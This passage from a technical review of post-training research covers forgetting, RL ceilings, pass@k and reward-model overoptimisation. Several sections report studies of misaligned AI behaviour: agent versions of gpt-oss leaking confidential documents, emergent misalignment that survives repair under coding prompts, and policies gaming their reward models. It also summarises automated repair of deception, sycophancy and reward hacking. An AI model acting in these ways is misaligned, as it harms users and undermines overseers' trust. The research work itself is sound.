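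This leaves many ways to get a perfect score. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the network starts with a probability of 60% on "4", 20% on "8" and 20% on odd digits. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and rewards the even ones. If this training removes the odd digits and keeps the proportions of the rest, the network ends with 75% on "4" and 25% on "8", a KL divergence of 0.22 from the start. Supervised labels might instead call every even image an "8". A network that learned those labels perfectly would get the same score, but its KL divergence from the start would be 1.61, about seven times as large. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying conditions and with right-or-wrong rewards, policy-gradient training ends at the perfect policy closest to the start.

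Distance from the starting model also predicted forgetting. The best predictor was KL(starting model ‖ policy), which reverses the order used in the RLHF penalty and averages over the answers the starting model would give. Measured on the new task alone, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network, regardless of training method. The usual order explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the best predictor explained 71%. Developers can use this measure to watch for forgetting without having to list and test every ability the model might lose.

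Two further tests supported the explanation. In the first, the researchers worked out the set of digit labels closest to the network's original answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, they compared four algorithms on the science questions. Two learned from the model's current answers and two from a fixed set of other answers, and in each pair only one algorithm also learned from wrong answers. Both algorithms that used current answers caused less forgetting, so learning from wrong answers was not the deciding factor.

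Other researchers have confirmed that models forget less with reinforcement learning, but found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Its KL estimates used only 100 examples, which adds noise, but some models with higher KL divergence also forgot less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined circuits, the groups of internal components that work together on a task, in the same Qwen model. Reinforcement learning preserved more circuits than supervised fine-tuning, but the model learned the new task more slowly, and KL divergence alone did not fully predict what it forgot. In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained models on one task after another. They forgot little with reinforcement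 learning and much more with supervised fine-tuning.

InstructGPT does not fit this account well, because it learned from its own answers under a KL penalty and still got worse on several benchmarks. Part of the loss may come from the supervised fine-tuning that preceded RLHF. The type of reward may also matter. Once a model solves every problem in a right-or-wrong task, the reward no longer drives further change, but a reward model's score can nearly always go a little higher, so training can keep changing the model. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test training with reward models, or models as large as those leading developers now train.

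For repeated rounds of feedback, the evidence favours collecting comparisons of the current model's answers. Running DPO on an old set of comparisons saves labour, but SimPO, a close relative of DPO that was run on fixed pairs of answers, was one of the two algorithms that caused more forgetting in the science test.

### How later training and new settings expose shallow changes

Later training can also make a model forget what it learned from feedback. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned several models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. The further a model moved from its starting point, the lower it scored for both safety and helpfulness. Larger models lost less. A developer who adds maths training after RLHF therefore needs to recheck the model's safety and helpfulness, or put the preference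 training last, as DeepSeek did with R1.

Good behaviour may also fail to carry over from conversation to action. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes three versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, that researchers trained to follow a written character, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. None of them showed severe misalignment when answering questions. The researchers also tested the models as agents in simulated situations, for example with access to confidential documents. The original model took harmful actions in 2.4% of these tests. Two versions whose training centred on rules did so in 9.6% and 6.5%, and some sent the documents to an outside address. The third version, whose training explained the values behind the rules, did so in 3.7%, which was not clearly different from the original's rate.

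The rates are low and come from one small model, so they do not show that character training generally makes agents worse. But a developer who tested only the model's answers to questions would have missed the increase.

### Whether more training can repair a known fault

Starting with a faulty model lets researchers test directly whether further training repairs it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. It then trained them on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. After 10,000 examples, a faulty version of GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation, but it still gave a substantial number when the prompt included a system message about coding. GPT-4o showed the same pattern.

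The further training changed how the model behaved in ordinary conversation but left the fault in place elsewhere. More examples steadily improved the standard score, so a developer who watched only that score would have concluded that the repair was working and then that it was complete.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, made-up claims and reward hacking, and gave each one to a team of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes on one GPU for each attempt. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

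Each fault had between three and five tests that approached it in different ways. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the tests covered three different types. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method that fixed the fault in two settings but had no effect in a third scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

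The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, where another AI system tried to provoke the fault, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case.

The full system reduced sycophancy but did not remove it. In runs that measured which parts of the system mattered, it closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. Choosing the best result from roughly 150 scored attempts also makes that result look somewhat better than it is, although the unseen test and the simulated conversations provide a check on this.

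Several differences could explain why this training generalised better than the repair of GPT-4.1. The most important is probably the range of situations it had to cover. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, much as the effect of ordinary examples of good behaviour did not carry over to coding prompts. The agents could also change their approach based on which attempts had failed, whereas the GPT models received more of the same training. Chen and colleagues also worked on weaknesses that the small models already had, while the GPT models had learned their faults from deliberate training, which may have tied the behaviour to a context. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

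The successful methods also fit the findings on forgetting. About 74% of the methods that the agents proposed used text that the target model had written, which should keep the changes small. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. The preferences came from automatic rules and tests rather than labellers, so the study supports repair through post-training in general more than repair through human feedback.

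A final experiment came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only those ten faults, so the two models may differ more in other respects.

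All of these repairs depended on someone knowing about the fault and having a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only during agentic work that lasts for days, where each repair attempt would take far longer than 30 minutes. They also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

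## When further training stops paying and a new base model is needed

Further post-training is worthwhile only while the model has room to improve. Reinforcement learning on a fixed base model brings diminishing gains as compute grows, and performance approaches a limit called the RL ceiling. A developer close to that limit needs to know whether the base model or the training method is causing it, because changing the method usually costs far less than pretraining a new model.

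### How the gains level off

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance changes with compute. They trained language models on maths problems with checkable answers and held back 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these problems 16 times, and the share of correct attempts was its pass rate. The pass rates followed an S-shaped curve:

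R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. At C_mid, the model has made half the possible gain and scores 40%. At ten times C_mid, it has made about 91% of the gain and scores 56%, and at a hundred times C_mid, it scores just under 60%. If C_mid is one unit of compute, the first unit adds 20 points, the next nine add 16 and the next ninety add only 3.

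Real curves levelled off faster than this, because B was usually between 1.6 and 2.5. The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Its fitted curve has a ceiling of 64.5%, a C_mid of about 10,900 hours and a B of 1.7. By that curve, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. Another 100,000 hours would have taken it to 99%.

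A developer can find this out before finishing such a run. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run closely followed the prediction. But when they fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, to the same data, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-shaped curve assumes that a ceiling exists, and they considered only ceilings between 45% and 80%, so the main evidence for the curve is that it predicted later results correctly.

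The ceiling also applies only to problems like those in training. Some runs with small batches (few answers per update) stopped improving on other benchmarks while they were still improving on the held-back problems.

### What raises the ceiling and what only changes the speed

The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the base model. These are the largest changes that Khatri and colleagues measured, with a margin of error of about 2 points:

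| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| Larger base model (8B model to Llama 4 Scout) | 61% | 71% |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | 52% | 61% |
| Longer answers (14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 61% | 64.5% |
| Larger batches (768 to 2,048 answers) | 61% | 64.5% |

Scout, a Meta model with 16 expert networks, uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. It outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, so a better base model can also reduce the compute needed for later training. That comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain Scout, and the two models were pretrained differently, so size may not explain the whole difference.

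More precise arithmetic produced almost as large a gain without a new base model. In these experiments, one set of GPUs generated answers and another updated the model. They ran different software, which calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Each update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors distorted the training. Running the final layer in 32-bit precision removed much of the mismatch.

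The loss formula also affected the ceiling. With DAPO, a common formula, the model stops learning from a token in an answer once the token's probability has moved past a set limit. An alternative, CISPO, limits the token's influence but lets the model keep learning from it, and its ceiling was much higher.

Other choices, such as how the software averaged the loss across answers and how it scaled the advantages, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Having some GPUs generate new answers while others updated the model reduced idle time, and affected speed much more than the ceiling. Using 8, 16, 24 or 32 answers per problem, with the total number of answers held constant, made little difference to either.

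The distinction is less clear once a developer combines the best choices. Khatri and colleagues built a full recipe, then reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings stayed within the margin of error, including that of the version without the more precise arithmetic. The other improvements had apparently made the 8-billion-parameter model less sensitive to the mismatch, although the extra precision still helped Scout. A low ceiling may therefore come from a combination of weaknesses in the method.

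Short trials can also favour the wrong method. According to the fitted curves, the small-batch run had reached 79% of its possible gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the large-batch run had reached 21%. The large-batch run later overtook it. A developer who compared them at that point would have chosen the method with the lower ceiling, and might eventually have blamed the base model for that ceiling.

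Some runs stop improving because training has broken down. The researchers' first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 hours, when more than 10% of answers exceeded the length limit. Performance in such runs got worse and did not recover without intervention. The full recipe kept the share of cut-off answers below 5% for most of the training of the 8-billion-parameter model. Checking this share is an easy way to tell a broken run from one that is close to its ceiling.

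### How pretraining affects the ceiling

To see how pretraining affects the ceiling on further training, researchers need many base models that differ only in their pretraining, which would be extremely expensive with large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues used chess instead. They trained small language models, with a vocabulary of just 81 tokens, to predict the moves in human games. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles by reinforcement learning, giving a reward only if every move matched the solution.

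The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20 million to 680 million parameters. The best predictor of a model's final performance was its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts moves in games it has not seen. Models with lower loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. Weaker base models did not catch up with further training, and the rank correlation between loss and performance strengthened from −0.93 with little reinforcement learning to −0.99 with the most.

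Shen and colleagues combined these results in a formula:

performance = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(C / C_ref).

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term gives the performance at that reference amount. According to the fitted formula, reducing the pretraining loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves from about 24% to 43%. The second term gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which depends more on the amount of pretraining data than on model size. With ten times as much pretraining data, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds roughly 1.7 percentage points more.

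The formula describes the part of the curve where performance is still rising steadily, so it doesn't include a ceiling. Shen and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter models, because the others weren't trained long enough. Across ten of these models with different amounts of pretraining, the ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. More pretraining raised the ceiling without a change in model size, so a low ceiling doesn't always call for a larger model.

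The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning was only 5% at small budgets. Starting reinforcement learning earlier gave the model more practice, but not enough to make up for weaker pretraining. At the largest budgets the best share was 32%, because further pretraining was bringing smaller gains. The best share also rose with model size, as the formula predicts.

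A smaller experiment on maths showed the same pattern. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions along the way. They then gave each version the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with longer pretraining scored higher at the same amount of reinforcement learning and also improved faster. Since all 14 came from a single pretraining run, the result suggests that a developer could raise the maximum performance reachable through post-training by continuing pretraining from a saved version instead of starting again, though they would still have to repeat the post-training.

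It is uncertain how well the formula applies to leading models. When the researchers predicted the results of the 680-million-parameter models from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, about three times the error for the other sizes. Leading models are hundreds of times larger. The experiments also used chess, which has exact rules and needs no knowledge of the world, so the direction of these effects is more likely to carry over than their size.

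### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

A rising pass rate could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a probability p of success,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@16 of 56% and a pass@256 of almost 100%. Averaged over many problems, pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at a large k estimates how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

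Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models at maths, programming and visual reasoning when they had only one or a few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training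 made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but did not give them fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

A model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school maths problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one attempt reached the right answer through valid reasoning. Programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

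Distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems that models could solve. It lets a developer get past the base model's limits without pretraining a new one, but only if a stronger model already exists.

#### The case that training does add abilities

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths and tracked individual problems. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so pass@256 fell.

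Their explanation starts with how training examples were selected. The model made eight attempts at each problem. If one was correct, the model's success rate on that problem was probably around one in eight, which already gives a pass@256 of nearly 100%. More training on that problem could make the model more reliable, but it could not raise pass@256. It could also make the model's answers less varied, which is a disadvantage on problems that only an unusual approach solves.

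Most of the training used such problems, and much of it barely improved even first-attempt accuracy. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept nearly all of the first-attempt accuracy and more of the model's ability to solve a problem within 256 attempts.

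The researchers then trained a version only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Many algorithms learn nothing from such problems because every attempt gets the same score. This version still learned by making its wrong answers less likely, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks. A less extreme method, which concentrated on problems with few or no successes, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks and also improved pass@1.

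The largest gain in pass@256 was on AIME 2025, a maths competition with only 30 problems, where it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems. On the other three benchmarks the gain was at most 0.4 points. These results are better evidence that reinforcement learning can avoid narrowing a model's range than that it can greatly extend that range. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also used only 7-billion-parameter models and one set of training problems.

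Longer training on a wider range of tasks may further extend the range of problems a model can solve. For ProRL, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Khatri and colleagues write that the trained model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model's range grew on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but levelled off on others. Khatri and colleagues trained for 3.5 times as many steps as ProRL but measured average pass rates, which cannot show whether a model's range grew.

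#### Why both sides can be right

A pass@256 of zero doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 77% chance that all 256 attempts fail. Training might then raise its success rate to one in 100, which gives a pass@256 of 92%. Researchers could disagree about whether this is a new ability or a rare one made more common.

The distinction is even less clear when a problem has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving the smaller skills that a complex problem combines. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 40% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem 35% of the time. Training has only made existing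 skills more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

In the chess experiments, researchers could see this happen within single decisions. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the model's top three choices. In one puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one, but by the end of training the right move was its first choice.

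Reinforcement learning also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, which offset many of the discoveries. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, even as pass@1 rose. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning. The models also learned to search more moves without searching deeper, and they still did poorly on lines longer than five moves.

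According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is that the effect of training depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's abilities. Training makes the model more reliable at tasks it can already do and may produce new behaviour near the limit, but far beyond it the model makes no correct attempts to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that, in standard training, the model therefore learns least from the problems that would extend its abilities most. A curriculum that starts with easier problems could help if they bring the harder ones within reach.

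New abilities may also transfer poorly to tasks unlike those used in training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that reasoning learned from verifiable rewards helps much less with general questions than with problems that have checkable answers. A developer who wants broad improvement can't assume that training longer on maths will provide it.

### What changes when the reward comes from people

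All of these experiments used verifiable rewards, so the reward and the test both measured whether the answer was correct. In RLHF, the reward model's score can keep rising through overoptimisation after the answers have stopped improving, so a curve fitted to the score would predict the wrong ceiling. A developer needs fresh human judgements at several points during training to find the real ceiling.

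Further training may also stop helping because of the reward model rather than the base model. DeepSeek cut short R1's preference training to avoid reward hacking, but the model could still have had plenty of room to improve. Pretraining a better base model would not by itself fix the reward model, so the first thing to try would be improving the reward model or the comparisons it is trained on.

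Measuring pass@k is also much harder without an automatic checker. With 500 prompts and 256 answers to each, a developer has 128,000 answers to judge. At two minutes per answer, judging one version of one model takes more than 4,200 hours. An automatic checker can judge that many maths answers very quickly. Developers without one have to judge smaller samples, which will miss the rare good answers that show what a model could learn to do.

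The loss of variety probably does apply to human feedback. Chen, Zheng and colleagues note earlier findings that RLHF makes models' answers less diverse. This may matter little for a chatbot that gives one answer to each question, but it matters more if the developer plans further rounds of training, because each round can only reward answers that the current model produces.

A learned reward also changes how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, Wilhelm compared automatic rules with a learned model that scored each reasoning step. The runs with the highest reward spent about 72% of their compute on updating the policy when they used rules and about 44% when they used the learned model, partly because scoring the answers took up some of the budget.

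The best stopping point also depended on the measure. Runs with many updates usually got the most final answers right, but runs with fewer updates did better with a separate judge of reasoning quality. The differences were small and came from few runs. Still, a developer who checked only final answers could have kept training after reasoning quality had started to fall.

### Choosing between another round and a better base model

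A flat curve is not enough reason to pretrain a new model. Many causes that are easier to fix can be tested, such as answers that are too short, batches that are too small, arithmetic that is too imprecise, or a reward model whose scores no longer track quality. In the experiments on 8-billion-parameter models, fixing problems like these raised the ceiling by 3.5 to 9 points without further pretraining.

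If the method is sound, sampling many answers from a base model shows how much further training could improve it. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model that Chen, Zheng and colleagues used solved 28.5% of problems on the first attempt and 78.5% within 256 attempts. Training with a standard algorithm raised the first-attempt score to 39.6%. Even allowing for some lucky guesses, this was far below what the base model achieved with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found a similarly large gap with all six algorithms they tested. When the gap is this large, better reinforcement learning could bring large gains before the base model becomes the main limit.

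If hundreds of attempts produce almost no good answers, repeating the same training is unlikely to help. The remedy that takes the fewest resources to try is training on easier problems that build up to the hard ones. Distillation from a stronger model is another, but a frontier developer may not have one. The remaining options are to continue pretraining the existing model or to pretrain a larger one.

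Shen and colleagues suggest alternating between pretraining and reinforcement learning, switching whenever the other would bring a larger gain. They did not test this, but their results suggest that very early reinforcement learning would achieve little, because a weakly pretrained model rarely earns a reward.

If a new base model learns faster by as much as Scout did, each later round of training needs less compute, and the savings over several rounds help offset the cost of pretraining. Human feedback may not become cheaper in the same way. The new model writes different answers, so comparisons of the old model's answers provide less information about the new ones, and labellers may have to redo some of their work.

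## The reward model: how it scales and how it fails

Existing comparisons become less useful both when a developer changes the base model and during every reinforcement learning run. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers that are less and less like the ones it was trained on.

Developers accept this because labelling every answer is impractical. Reading the 256,000 answers from InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage at two minutes each would take more than 8,500 hours. Labellers would also have to keep pace with training, since each update depends on the scores of answers the policy has just produced.

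Training also magnifies the reward model's errors. Each update makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that the reward model overrates. A mistake that affects one in a thousand typical answers barely shows in tests of the reward model, but it can ruin a policy that learns to write that kind of answer every time.

### Measuring overoptimisation without human judges

To find the point where true quality starts to fall, researchers need judgements of quality at many stages of many training runs. Human judgements on that scale are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as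 better. They then trained smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels.

The researchers optimised answers against each proxy using reinforcement learning with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, and separately using best-of-n selection. They tracked the gold score in both cases. Best-of-n selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score.

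One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers and a muddled sentence about a tornado from 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The proxy then picked a description of a pothole from 30,000 answers, which got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would disagree with that score. The gold model is also imperfect, and the experiment cannot detect its mistakes because it defines the gold score as correct.

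### Where true quality peaks

Results for a single prompt jump around like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the average gold score is

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The starting policy scores 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold score. The coefficient α reflects the early gains from optimisation, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation erodes them. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty's coefficient in the RLHF objective.

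Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gold score there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β times that value of d.

Suppose that α is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and that β is 0.2 for both. These values are illustrative.

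| Distance from the starting policy | Best-of-n: KL | Best-of-n: gold score | RL: KL | RL: gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the peak distance | 1.6 | 0.94 | 14 | 1.25 |
| Peak distance | 6.25 | 1.25 | 55 | 1.48 |
| Twice the peak distance | 25 | 0 | 218 | 0.91 |

The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the gold score in this example peaks at about 1,400 answers per prompt. With 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, the gold score would still be 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, so the cost of generating answers keeps developers from reaching the worst of the decline.

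Reinforcement learning offers no such protection, because without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In this example, a developer who trained for twice the optimal number of steps would lose more than a third of the gain. They would not see the loss in the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

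Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula as strictly, and it cannot be accurate very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

In these experiments, the gold score at any given KL divergence was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds, a developer who uses the penalty still has to know when to stop training.

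### Why the score and the quality come apart

Selection alone explains part of the gap. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then only 1 point better than the mean on average, because error accounts for the other point. The proxy score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so errors of this kind cannot make true quality fall.

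Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model may learn to score length highly, and training then pushes the policy towards answers far too long to be useful. They had seen InstructGPT-style policies do this in other experiments.

The GPT-3 models in the study were too weak to deliberately manipulate their reward model, so the fitted curves do not cover that behavior. Gao and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying the curves to more capable models.

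Training on preferences without a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The formula developed for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, although a quadratic curve in the square root of KL divergence did about as well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. According to a later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before training has completed one pass through the preference data.

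### What larger reward models and more comparisons buy

A larger reward model delays the decline. When Gao and colleagues kept the policy and the data the same, larger proxies reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. In the example above, cutting β from 0.2 to 0.18 raises the peak from 1.48 to 1.86. Because the trend is smooth, a developer can test a few small reward models and estimate how much a larger one would help.

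Reward models also improved with more comparisons, but only above about 2,000. Below that, models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times brought no improvement, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a much better reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating RLHF as choosing from a pool of answers whose true quality follows a bell curve. In this model, the largest possible average gain is

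s × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers in the pool that could serve as replies to a given prompt.

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a developer has no information about the quality of any others, so at best they can find the best of those 2M. The logarithm appears because the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is 1, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow up to 5.4, so a thousand times as many comparisons raise the limit by 38%.

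Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose with the square root of log M, as predicted. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted far worse. The trend held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise changed a third of the labels, which supports the earlier point that random labelling errors tend to cancel out.

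The formula also suggests that the amount of KL divergence in training should increase with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Stopping sooner wastes information in the labels, and going further risks overoptimisation. But a developer can't simply use log M as the limit in reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers without training a policy, and none of their labels came from people.

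For the improvement claim, this means that early comparisons help a lot and later ones help much less, if they are similar to those already in the pool. Labels for a new type of task, or for answers that a changed policy now produces, can help more.

### How far RLHF scales with larger models and more compute

The slow returns also appear when researchers train policies and test them on ordinary benchmarks. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters. They varied the size of the reward model, the size of the policy and the number of answers the policy wrote to each training prompt. These are the average scores of a 9-billion-parameter policy on five benchmarks of maths, science, programming and general knowledge, after training with PPO:

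| Reward model | Answers per prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | 50.7 |
| 9 billion parameters | 4 | 52.3 |
| 9 billion parameters | 16 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 4 | 53.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 | 53.6 |

The rise from 50.7 to 52.3 combines gains of two to three points on three benchmarks with small losses on the other two. Using four times as many answers added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and almost nothing with the larger one. The researchers also had more than 200,000 training prompts, but most of the improvement came early in training. After that, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores barely changed.

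Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A stronger policy probably makes fewer of the mistakes that a given reward model can detect, so a developer who keeps improving the policy has to keep improving the reward model too.

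These results are weaker evidence about human preferences than the study's title suggests. Hou and colleagues trained their reward models on preference data for general chat, but they used right-or-wrong labels for maths and code. The benchmarks in the table all have known answers. On AlignBench, a test of chat quality in Chinese, the smaller reward model did better than the larger one, and scores dropped sharply with 16 answers per prompt. The researchers suspect the larger model fitted noise in the preference data.

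Part of the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues found that using a reward model to pick the best of several answers raised reasoning scores considerably more than training against it did. The reward model could therefore identify better answers that the trained policy did not reliably produce.

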